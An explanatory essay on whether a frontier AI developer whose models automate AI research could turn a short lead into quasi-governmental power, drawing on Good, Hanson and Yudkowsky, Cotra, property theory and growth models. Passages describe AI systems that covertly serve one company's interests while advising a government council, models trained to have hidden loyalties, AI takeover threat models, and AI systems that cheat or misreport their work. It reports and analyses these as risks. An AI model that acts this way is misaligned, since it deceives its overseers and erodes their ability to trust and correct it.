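# Concentration of power in one AI developer whose systems build their own successors

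## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train artificial intelligence (AI) systems by running huge amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips. This produces a program, called a model, that can write text and software or work through a research problem. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far. If one frontier developer's models came to do most of the work of designing better models, the company might pull far ahead of its rivals and use its position to dominate markets, work and research. Some writers think it would then hold powers that normally belong to governments.

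For most of the field's history, people proposed changes to a model or its training, wrote the code, ran experiments on the company's chips and decided which results to keep. An AI system builds its own successor when it does that work in their place. The developer can still train the successor as a separate model, using code the older model wrote and experiments it chose and interpreted. The older model needn't edit itself while it runs.

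People often use three terms for this interchangeably. AI R&D automation means using AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces new ones. It can be partial, as when AI does nearly all of a company's coding but staff still choose the experiments. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which one model does much of the work of building a more capable model, which is better at research and so does more of the work on the next. An intelligence explosion is a speed-up that fits years of AI progress into months or less. A company can automate R&D without starting this loop, because faster coding helps little if the company is short of chips. Even if the loop starts, it may not cause an explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. A company's report that AI writes most of its code is therefore good evidence of automation but only weak evidence that an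 explosion is coming.

If research speeds up, a developer's lead in time can stay the same while the capability gap, which is how much better its system is than a rival's, grows. Suppose a rival repeats everything the leader does exactly six months later. At the ordinary pace of research, the leader's system is always half a year of progress better. If research becomes ten times faster, the leader's system is five years of progress better, measured at the old pace, though the rival is still only six months behind.

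### Five steps

With those terms, the argument goes as follows.

1. AI systems come to do most of the AI research at a frontier developer.
2. The developer that gets there first turns a short lead into a large capability gap.
3. It keeps exclusive access to its best system, or controls who else gets to use it.
4. It turns the gap into control over prices, jobs and research.
5. No rival or government can check it.

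Each step can fail independently, and the later sections test them. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a survey by a non-profit that gives career advice, lists several ways power might stay distributed. There might be no intelligence explosion, or it might end quickly and let developers who are behind catch up. Commercial competition might keep the best models available to customers. Existing laws and institutions might be enough to spread the gains and prevent abuse, especially since most people who hold power today stand to lose it.

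The steps also aren't equally demanding. A company that sells its best system to everybody can still set the price, so part of step 4 holds even if step 3 fails. If step 2 fails, several near-equal companies remain, and what they could do together is closer to what competition law usually covers.

### From Good to the 2017 emails

The oldest part of the argument is the idea that machines could design better machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His reasoning did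 not involve companies, and he wrote about mankind as though it were a single party with one interest in the result.

A company does appear in the blog debate that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist receiving a business plan from a fictional firm, UberTool Corp. UberTool has found a set of tools that are unusually good at improving one another. It plans to sell a few minor patents, keep its main improvements to itself and use each generation of tools to build the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. If the tools are AI systems, this plan covers most of the first four steps.

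Hanson told the story because he doubted it, and he tested it against the case of Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse. His team was as well placed as any to pull far ahead of everyone else, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of people who make and use tools.

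Yudkowsky expected the opposite. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of the two men's predictions, quotes his summary of it as "a fast, local increase in capability", on a timescale of weeks or hours. His reason was that throughout history, whatever did the improving stayed almost fixed while its products got better. Evolution produced cats without itself improving much, and scientists built on one another's discoveries with the same brains as the first farmers. An AI system that can redesign AI systems would improve the thing doing the improving. Engelbart's team had better screens and software, but the people using them were no smarter, so on this view their failure is weak evidence about step 1.

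That seems a fair answer on speed, but it's less convincing on why the gains would stay in one place. Hanson listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap widens when earlier wins help a firm win again, or when a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices. It narrows when information leaks, standards are shared, or firms buy inputs from one another. He thought farming and industry had spread less unequally than earlier transitions mainly because information had come to leak more easily. A frontier developer with an automated workforce might escape part of his objection, since it could run something like his large community of tool builders on its own chips. The community of users would be harder to replace, and a company that keeps its best system to itself loses much of what it would have learned from them.

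The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made "decisive strategic advantage" the standard term for the most extreme outcome of this process. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes it as enough superiority for overwhelming military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. The five steps don't require that much superiority. A company could set the terms on which banks, hospitals and ministries work without being able to defeat an army, though whether that would amount to governing is a separate question.

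By 2017, some of the people trying to build such systems shared this worry. OpenAI was then a small non-profit whose founders were negotiating over a for-profit company to pay for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. On 20 September 2017, two of the founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, emailed Elon Musk and Sam Altman to say that Musk's proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". OpenAI (2024) later published the email. It reminded Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that he feared one under Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind. Musk had argued that their freedom to leave was their greatest power. Sutskever and Brockman disagreed, arguing that once a company is on track to AGI, it matters more than any individual in it.

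OpenAI chose and framed these emails while Musk was suing it, so they should be read with some care. Musk had written a week earlier that he would have initial control but that "this will change quickly", and he sketched a board of perhaps sixteen people on which he would have a quarter of the influence. In their email, Sutskever and Brockman also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI connected to his political goals. The exchange does show that the founders of a leading developer thought, before they had anything resembling AGI, that how the company was governed might matter to the whole world, though it isn't evidence that they were right about the technology.

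### Two recent versions

Ajeya Cotra, who writes on AI forecasting, gave a short modern version of the argument in *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026). She starts from the idea that defenders need the same technology as attackers. Police need cars to catch criminals in cars, and software developers now similarly need AI to find and patch the flaws that other people's AI can find. Auditors may soon need it against automated fraud, and armies against other armies' AI. This dependence is tolerable while several companies sell systems of about the same quality, and she observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for the previous couple of years.

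An intelligence explosion would turn a short lead in time into a large gap in capability. Cotra thinks there is "a good chance" that a company a few months ahead when AI matches human researchers would quickly have a system vastly more powerful than any competitor's. Nobody else's AI would then be good enough to defend against it. Using Anthropic's model as her example, she writes, "We might be forced to rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude".

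From there she sees two routes to power. In one, the company sells to the state, and the police and the military come to depend on systems whose real loyalty, if the company has trained them that way, is to its values or its chief executive. In the other, the company sells its best system to nobody and uses it to develop weapons that could threaten the US military. She calls the second route plausible and puts no number on either, and both hang on how fast the explosion goes. (Her remedies, which concern outside access to internal models and training models to obey the law, belong with the other safeguards.)

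Cotra mostly adds a reason to believe the last of the five steps. If the regulator's analysts, the army's planners and the auditors all work with the leading company's product, any check on the company depends on that product. Rapid technological change makes this worse because people have less time to respond. A thought experiment in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compresses the century after 1925 into ten years, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Still, governments have options that Cotra's short essay doesn't explore. Linch, a commenter on the essay, thought it much more likely that the state would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies, which would move the concentrated power into the executive branch.

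A hypothetical scenario from 80,000 Hours combines the two. In 2029, a US company called Apex AI builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists. Within months, competitors, including some in China, begin their own intelligence explosions. The US government, afraid of losing to China, places all American AI development under a classified Oversight Council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex uses its early lead to secure three of the nine seats, and it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

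By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox AI, which would give one company 60% of the country's AI computing power. The council's economic models predict collapse if the merger fails, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Those models run on Apex's systems, which subtly further Apex's interests in ways that less advanced models can't detect. By 2035, the executives of the two companies could seize the council outright, but they don't need to, because their systems draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options.

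Apex never has a lead that rivals cannot close. It uses a few months in the lead to gain board seats and a role in government, which it keeps after the lead is gone. The scenario therefore depends much less on step 2 than Cotra's argument does, and more on the government inviting the company in and then failing to notice what its advisers are doing. 80,000 Hours calls the story very stylised, and a story can only show that the steps fit together. The starting point is also far off, since 80,000 Hours says no company today earns as much as 1% of world GDP.

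### The owner as the problem

The danger in this argument is what an owner could do with an AI system that follows the owner's wishes. Readers may be more familiar with a different danger from the news, in which an AI system escapes human control and pursues its own goals. 80,000 Hours points out that a company that replaces its staff with AI needs fewer people to agree to its decisions, so control may rest with a very small group or even a single chief executive.

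The two worries share most of their premises. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into doctrines, and supporters of two of these expect AI to automate AI research soon and progress to be extremely fast after that. Supporters of the "dominance doctrine" think the operators can keep control of the result, so the first developer will dominate everyone else, while supporters of the "extinction doctrine" expect humanity to lose control to the AI itself. A third group expects AI to replace much human work without overturning the economic or political order, but even some of them fear an extreme concentration of wealth. Parts of step 4 could therefore come true without an intelligence explosion.

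Hanson and Yudkowsky had already talked past each other on this point in 2008. Hanson wrote about whether a dominant competitor would be "friendly", and Yudkowsky objected that he himself used the word to describe an AI's ultimate values, regardless of who came out ahead. Good was optimistic on the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. A perfectly docile machine meets that condition, but the condition doesn't specify whose instructions the machine follows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accordingly lists takeover by AI separately from takeover by whoever controls AI far smarter than people.

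A remedy for one danger can make the other worse. Having several companies at the same level would guard against a single dominant one, but Cotra notes that a tighter race leaves each company less slack to work on keeping its systems under control. 80,000 Hours observes that a sole developer would have no competitive pressure to skimp on safety. Some measures help with both dangers. For example, auditing a model for hidden objectives is useful whether a person or an earlier AI system put them there.

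## When does a company's power amount to governing?

A company that has no army but sets the terms on which banks, hospitals and ministries work is certainly powerful. Calling its power quasi-governmental is a stronger claim: that others must in practice obey those terms, with no realistic exit and no appeal. Whether that is fair depends on what counts as governing, which American scholars were already debating in the 1920s with landlords, gas companies and factory owners in mind.

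### Owning things and ruling people

Lawyers inherited from Rome a distinction between *dominium*, an individual's rule over things, and *imperium*, a prince's rule over people. The philosopher Morris Cohen argued in *Property and Sovereignty* (1927) that "dominion over things is also imperium over our fellow human beings". Under feudal law, he pointed out, a baron who owned the land also ran the local court, nominated the priest and decided whom his wards could marry. Modern owners have lost those privileges but kept the right to exclude other people. Anyone who needs the owner's food, house or land has to get the owner's consent, and the owner can attach conditions.

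Cohen added that owners can in effect tax other people. When a court rules that a gas company may earn 6% on its investment, it protects what the company already has and also awards it a share of what other people will produce in future. Cohen thought that this power, combined with command over the work of many people who can't support themselves independently, was the essence of political sovereignty.

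Cohen thought people always need some form of government, and he wanted owners who govern to carry public duties. He was not arguing against private property. The owner of a city tenement already had to light the halls, keep the roof sound and provide fire escapes. Cohen thought these duties made the owner a public official who lived on his tenants' fees.

Owning something doesn't always amount to ruling, since the owner of an umbrella can exclude everyone from it without governing anybody. Arthur Ripstein argues in *Property and Sovereignty: How to Tell the Difference* that owners and sovereigns can both tell others what to do, but differ in the scope of their authority. A landlord can forbid a tenant to paint the walls, but can't tell the whole street which side to drive on. Scope matters for a frontier developer because the same AI system might be used in nearly every kind of work.

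Cohen added that owners have this power only to the extent that other people need what they own. Four years earlier, the legal scholar Robert Hale had examined how such need gives owners power. His *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) considers the choices open to a man who owns nothing. Although no law forbids him to eat, property law forbids him to eat any particular food without its owner's permission. He can't grow food or make goods to sell, because other people own the land around him and the machinery, so he works for an employer. Hale argued that the employer's threat to withhold wages is effective in proportion to how hard it is to get a job elsewhere. A peanut seller can likewise withhold a five-cent bag until the buyer pays, but the buyer can easily go without or try another stall.

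The two cases differ in the outside option, the best alternative a person has if they refuse the terms. In Hale's argument, private power is a matter of degree that depends on how good that alternative is. He also saw pressure running both ways. Customers can withhold their money and workers their labour, and an employer who pays high wages because he fears a walkout is also giving in to pressure. Hale called all of this coercion and warned that he did not mean the word as a condemnation.

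Hale's broad use of the word "coercion" causes problems. *Are Markets Coercive?*, an essay on the newsletter Bleeding Heart Libertarian, notes that left-wing legal scholars and "post-liberal" conservatives now both use Hale to indict capitalism. But people's rights over their own bodies are also state-backed rights to exclude, so by Hale's logic, someone who declines to donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it. If nearly everything is coercion, the word doesn't distinguish the arrangements worth worrying about. That seems right, and it's a good reason to judge a company by the alternatives people have rather than by whether it "coerces" them.

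### Employers and platforms

People can have poor alternatives and still have a say in the rules, and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made having a say central to her account of employers. In her lectures *When the Market Was “Left”* and *Private Government*, published as a book in 2017, she wrote that government exists wherever some people have the authority to give others orders in at least one part of life and can punish them for disobeying. The state is therefore only one example. She called a government private when the people under it have no say in how it operates and no standing to demand that it consider their interests, except perhaps in a few narrow cases. By this definition, a firm can be accountable to its shareholders and still be a private government to its staff.

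One of Anderson's examples is the Ford Motor Company, which in the early twentieth century sent inspectors to workers' homes unannounced. Ford paid $5 a day only to workers who kept the house clean, ate a healthy diet, stayed sober and took in no boarders. Employers in the United States can still, by default, fire someone for any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid, and she says only about half of American workers have even partial protection for what they say off duty.

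Most employers never use these powers to the full, but Anderson answers that being left alone is different from being safe from interference at will. An absolute monarch's favourite may live well, but the king can throw him in a dungeon on a whim. By the same reasoning, customers of a generous monopolist are insecure even while its prices stay low. Anderson's evidence is mostly about what American law permits, so it supports her claim about employers' authority better than any claim about how most workplaces feel. By her own count, about a quarter of employees understand that they work under a dictatorship, and about another 55% would find out after one oppressive decision.

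Employers give orders to their own staff, but digital platforms can also make rules for outsiders who trade with each other. According to the European University Institute's Global Governance Programme, writers once used "functional sovereignty" for international organisations with authority over a particular task. The law professor Frank Pasquale applied the phrase to platforms in 2017, in the LPE Project's *From Territorial to Functional Sovereignty*. A functional sovereign rules an activity, such as letting rooms or selling goods online, rather than a territory.

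Pasquale's main example is Amazon, which he describes as a maker of markets rather than a participant in them. Sellers and shoppers attract each other, so both find it harder to leave as the platform grows. Amazon also settles disputes between buyers and sellers. A buyer with a long purchase history may well do better with Amazon than in an overwhelmed small claims court, but Pasquale cites the legal scholar Rory van Loo's warning that the standards for deciding cases can be opaque.

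He also points to the cities that competed for Amazon's second headquarters. Chicago offered to let the company keep $1.32 billion of its own workers' income taxes. Stonecrest, Georgia, offered Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, the chance to be mayor of a 345-acre annex. These offers are good evidence that the cities were desperate for jobs, but weaker evidence that Amazon governed them, because a city that declined to bid would have been no worse off than before. Expulsion from Amazon's platform is closer to a government's punishment, because it leaves a seller who has built a business there much worse off.

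### A four-part test

Together these arguments suggest a test. A company has quasi-governmental authority over a group of people to the extent that all four of these hold:

1. **It sets terms that bind them.** Cohen's owners do this through the conditions they put on consent, and Pasquale's platforms do it for people trading with one another.
2. **They have no tolerable outside option.** This is Hale's point about the difficulty of finding another employer. "Tolerable" matters because people nearly always have some alternative, even if it's ruin.
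3. **They have no appeal and no vote.** This comes from Anderson. An appeal counts only if someone independent can overturn the company's decision.
4. **It can enforce its terms.** It may call on the police and courts, withdraw something people need, or use force of its own.

The fourth part covers cases that differ greatly in how much the power holder depends on the state. A landlord who needs the police to evict a tenant depends on the state, which can change the law or refuse to help. Merrill, in *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience*, criticises Cohen for treating private property and political sovereignty as a trade-off. People who want strong property rights also want a lot of help from the state in enforcing them against strangers and in transactions. A platform needs less of that help from day to day because it can close an account without calling anyone, but it still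 needs the state to protect its buildings and uphold its contracts. A company with soldiers needs much less outside help.

Three invented cases show how the parts work together.

| | Shop that raises its prices | Platform that expels a seller with no other channel | Chartered company with courts and soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets binding terms | Partly: only for those who buy | Met, for everyone who sells there | Met, for everyone in its territory |
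| No tolerable outside option | Not met: there is another shop nearby | Met, for this seller | Met, unless people can safely leave |
| No appeal or vote | Met | Partly: the platform reviews its own decision, and a court might help | Met: the company's own judges decide |
| Can enforce its terms | Partly: it can refuse to sell | Met: it closes the account | Met: it sends soldiers |

It would be a mistake to add these up as points, because being able to leave easily makes up for having no voice. The shop's customers have no vote on its prices, but nobody minds because they can go to another shop. If the other shop closes, the remaining shop has market power, which is the ability to keep prices above cost, or set other terms, without losing customers to rivals. Its customers may grumble and pay, but it hardly rules them if they can cheaply order the same goods by post.

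People depend on a company when they can't do without what it supplies and can't get it elsewhere. That alone doesn't mean the company governs them. A household may have only one gas pipe, but if a public regulator sets the price and hears complaints, the gas company doesn't control the terms. A seller who relies on an online platform, with no regulator to appeal to and no other way to reach customers, is governed by the platform within online selling, though a legislature could still overrule it. A chartered company, such as the East India Company, rules by force and can take people's property or lives as well as refuse to deal with them.

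### The case for calling it a large seller

Many economists and libertarian writers would reject the middle column. They would say that a company that uses no physical force and whose competitors can enter the market freely is a large seller, not a government. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, whom Anderson quotes at length, wrote that a firm has "no power of fiat". They compared firing a worker to no longer buying from a grocer, and telling an employee to type a letter rather than file a document to telling the grocer to sell you tuna instead of bread.

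The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard counted only violence as coercion. In an essay on Mises Daily, he criticised Friedrich Hayek for extending the term to a spouse's nagging. Nagging may be unpleasant, but the other partner can choose to leave.

Anderson thinks this confuses being free to leave with being free of authority. Mussolini was a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. She also disputes that firing and quitting are symmetrical, because a worker who quits doesn't remove the boss and may lose unemployment insurance. She compares choosing among employers who nearly all claim the same powers to being free to emigrate only to countries behind the Iron Curtain. These are good replies to the claim that freedom to leave abolishes authority, but they don't show that this freedom is worthless. Anderson accepts that it can give rulers a reason to restrain themselves.

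The objectors are right that physical force makes a difference in kind, because a company that can only stop selling to you leaves you with everything except its product. Anderson herself says that private governments have weaker sanctions than states and are generally easier to leave. The objectors are also right that free entry matters a great deal. If a new competitor can offer better terms, people have an outside option, so the second part of the test fails and the two sides agree about the result.

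Libertarians disagree about whether a company governs when competitors can't freely enter its market but nobody uses force. For a strict libertarian, the owner of the only well in a desert is still just a seller of water. That's hard to accept when the owner can make travellers do almost anything for a drink. But the objection rightly puts the burden of proof on anyone who says an AI developer governs. They have to show that its customers can't leave and that competitors can't enter, and a large market share alone doesn't establish either.

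### When is concentration extreme?

A company could meet this test by governing a few thousand sellers without threatening society as a whole. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) sets a much higher threshold. It borrows the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when other people resist. Concentration is extreme, under its definition, when AI lets one actor or a small group acquire enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, in a way that becomes entrenched and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, had described the risk more loosely in *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* as a small group amassing huge unchecked power over everyone else. Her description doesn't require that the power be irreversible.

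Stead and Hobbs also describe routes other than an intelligence explosion inside one company. For example, a developer could sell its AI widely but capture almost all of the economic benefit, or a company could control the hardware. They report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. This concentration also limits the power of AI developers, since a developer that depends on a single chip supplier has poor alternatives if the two can't agree on terms.

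Their account of entrenchment extends Hale's point about counter-pressure beyond companies. The worry that a company staffed by AI needs fewer people's agreement also applies to heads of state, because they have depended on generals and officials who could move against them. Workers who lose their jobs to AI also lose the ability to withhold their labour.

Stead and Hobbs count power as harmful only once someone uses it to disempower others. Anderson would object earlier. Suppose a developer could cut off every hospital in a country, with no court able to stop it, but never has. On Anderson's account, the developer already governs the hospitals. Stead and Hobbs would not yet count its power as harmful, because the developer hasn't used it to disempower anyone. Anderson's threshold will include some companies that would never have done any harm, but it's more useful as a warning, because once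 anyone can confirm that a concentration of power is irreversible, it's too late to prevent it.

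## Could self-improvement turn a short lead into one that rivals cannot close?

A hospital or ministry can refuse an AI developer's terms only while another company sells a system about as good. If research sped up enough, rivals only a few months behind could have no comparable system to sell.

The speed-up would come from a feedback loop. A developer's AI systems find ways to get the same ability out of fewer chips. The developer can then use the chips it already has to run more AI researchers or train better ones, which find the next improvement sooner.

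Faster chips would also speed up the loop, but chip factories take years to build, while a company can use better software almost at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) therefore focuses mainly on software. Its more than twenty authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Both companies are trying to automate AI research.

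By one estimate, OpenAI's chips alone could run enough AI systems to do the work of some 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas frontier developers currently employ thousands. The chips can produce about ten trillion tokens (short chunks of text) a day, and a model uses about half a million tokens on work that takes a human researcher a day. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers will cost no more to run than today's systems.

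### The growth model

Economists describe this loop with a model they first built for ordinary research. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI work a developer gets from a fixed stock of chips. Once AI does all the research, doubling A doubles the research workforce, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

The gain from more research labour is λ (lambda). Doubling the workforce multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. The rate at which ideas get harder to find is β (beta), and doubling A divides the pace by 2^β. Together they give the growth rate of A:

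g = g₀ × A^(λ−β)

Here g₀ is the initial growth rate, when A equals 1, and r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, the extra labour more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find, and each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the last. If r is exactly 1, growth stays steady, and if r is below 1, it slows.

The model also puts a number on the advantage over a rival that copies the leader's every step after a delay. If the delay is τ (tau) years, the advantage is whatever the leader gained in that time, so

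ln(A of leader ÷ A of rival) ≈ g × τ

If efficiency triples every year, a three-month lead makes the leader 3^0.25, or about 1.3, times as efficient as its rival. At ten times that pace, the same lead makes it 3^2.5, or about 16, times as efficient. This ratio keeps growing only if the growth rate, g, keeps rising, which requires r to be above 1. If r is below 1, a company that automates its research may still get a one-off jump in g, but its advantage then shrinks as progress slows.

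The figure of 16 assumes that the leader has been moving at ten times the old pace for the whole three months. If it has only just reached that speed, the ratio is about 6, using Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β. The ratio also depends on the starting pace. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast efficiency has been growing, several of them between 3x and 10x a year. At 10x a year, a three-month lead gives a ratio of 1.8 now and more than 300 at ten times the pace.

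The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests of AI ability, offers a rough way to convert an efficiency ratio into how much better one system is than another. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling efficiency does the same. A three-month lead would then be about 2 points today and 18 points if progress were ten times faster. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At the faster pace, the rival would be in roughly the position of a company trying to sell Claude 3.7 Sonnet against Opus 4.8.

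This calculation leaves out a lot. It assumes both companies have the same number of chips, but a rival with 16 times as many could run just as large an AI workforce. The leader might also earn more and buy more chips, which would widen the gap. The calculation also assumes that efficiency gains will keep raising ability at the same rate, which may not hold. Cunningham and colleagues cite Hans Gundlach and others, who found that many past improvements pay off mainly in very large training runs. A company that made a leap in algorithms without getting more chips might gain much less than 18 points.

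The calculation also assumes, perhaps most importantly, that the leader's advances don't spread to rivals. In practice, rivals read the leader's papers, hire its staff and copy its products.

### Is r above 1?

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in three subfields of AI with the number of people publishing in them. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of efficiency speeds up progress by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

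Those estimates are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fade. The estimates may be too high because the data come from years when developers were adding chips rapidly, and some progress that looks like the result of better ideas may have needed those chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, which would make them too low. On this evidence r is probably above 1, but a lower value would not be very surprising.

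Even if r is above 1, other things can hold the loop back. Besides diminishing returns, which r already measures, Chan and colleagues list three frictions: shortages of computing power or data, tasks that AI can't do, and steps that take a long time however many researchers work on them.

Computing power may be the most serious limit on self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If millions of automated researchers had to share the same chips for their experiments, many might spend their time waiting for access.

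In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace experiments, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Chan and colleagues interpret the evidence to mean that software alone can't produce an explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but might if researchers can learn enough from small ones. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive.

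A shortage of computing power would also give the advantage to the company with the most chips, which might not be the first one whose AI matches human researchers.

Data limits progress in some subjects more than others. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, a model can generate its own attempts and learn from the ones that work. AI research has some of this advantage, since an AI system can change a training method and see whether the result improves, whereas in biology it may have to wait for laboratory experiments.

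There is little evidence on which research tasks will be hardest for AI, but one study collected researchers' opinions. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished coming up with ideas from carrying them out, and many expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. A PhD student said that nobody can reliably predict which idea will change the field, so it's difficult to train a model to pick it. Eleven of the 25 mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

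Interviewees at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers see unreleased systems, but they also have a financial interest in believing in them, and strong believers are more likely to join these companies. Some academics said colleagues might consider them cranks for discussing an intelligence explosion. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and some of those came through personal contacts, so the interviews are better evidence of the reasons people give than of how common each view is.

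### Is the loop already strong enough?

The estimates of r describe a company that has fully automated its research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can already sustain an acceleration while people still do part of the work. Their test multiplies three quantities:

1. **The return to research.** This is λ/β again, but research effort now includes chips as well as people. Efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so they set it at about 1.
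2. **The gain in research effort from one more ECI point.** Nobody has measured this directly.
3. **The gain in ECI points from more efficiency.** They put this at 6.5 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency.

The loop sustains an acceleration only if the product is above 1, so one extra ECI point must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

For a rough comparison, they use a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Models gained 16 points between February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any productivity benefit, and Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold, and they think the staff's estimate is very likely too high.

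That conclusion depends on how fast efficiency has been growing. If it has grown tenfold a year on the same inputs, the return to research is about 2 instead of 1, and the threshold falls to about 7%. The claimed fourfold gain would then be enough. But technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Those gains come to between 2% and 4% a point, which is below the threshold under either assumption. Even these reports may overstate the gains, since an influential 2025 study of software developers found that AI had made them less productive.

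The self-improvement loop seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Self-improvement could still produce only a short spurt of progress. Suppose AI is very good at making software use chips efficiently but poor at inventing new kinds of model. If the software already gets half of what the chips can deliver, AI can at most double that. Further progress then depends on inventing new kinds of model, where AI is little help. Similarly, a leader might pull far ahead in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, without gaining much in work that is harder to check. Such a lead could still be dangerous if it extended to breaking into computers, but it would give the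 company less power over hospitals or ministries.

### How long each round takes

The growth model treats improvement as continuous. In reality a developer has to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, and argues that earlier models have neglected it. (Ord's r stands for 1 + λ − β, so his values aren't comparable with those of Chan and colleagues.)

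In the continuous model, if r stays above 1, efficiency reaches infinity by a definite date. Ord shows that this can't happen if each generation takes some minimum time, because only finitely many generations then fit before any given date, and each adds a finite improvement. Efficiency can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. That seems very unlikely, since training a large model can take three months or more and nobody expects that time to fall to zero.

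Ord thinks it more plausible that progress will speed up as AI replaces human work, settle into a much faster but steady rate once the generation time stops falling, and finally level off. In the lead formula, the gap stops widening once the rate is steady, though it could still be enormous.

The generation time also affects how much a lead matters. A company that is three months ahead is one generation ahead if each generation takes three months, and about thirteen ahead if each takes a week. In the first case, the leader has barely started to benefit from its better system when the rival gets one as good. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) makes a related point using a measure of how much further improvement each improvement leads to in the next round, similar to the number epidemiologists use for infections. If this number is 2 and a round takes six months,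 an advantage can at most double every six months, however much labour the company adds.

If the rival is still following the same path three months behind when progress levels off, it reaches the same level three months after the leader. So in this model, no lead is permanent by itself. To keep rivals from catching up, the leader must use the interval to do something such as buy up scarce chips or make governments dependent on it. Alternatively, the leader might level off at a higher point because it has more chips or better data. A company whose systems are years ahead could do a great deal in a few months, but that takes more than research speed.

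### How much research AI already does

According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The company also says that the share of R&D work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. The second figure is more relevant to self-improvement because it covers more than code, but Anthropic chose the measure and took the measurements itself.

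Anthropic tested judgement more directly by comparing its models with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research. In April 2026 its model Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. But OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, and AI systems still sometimes cheat or misreport what they have done.

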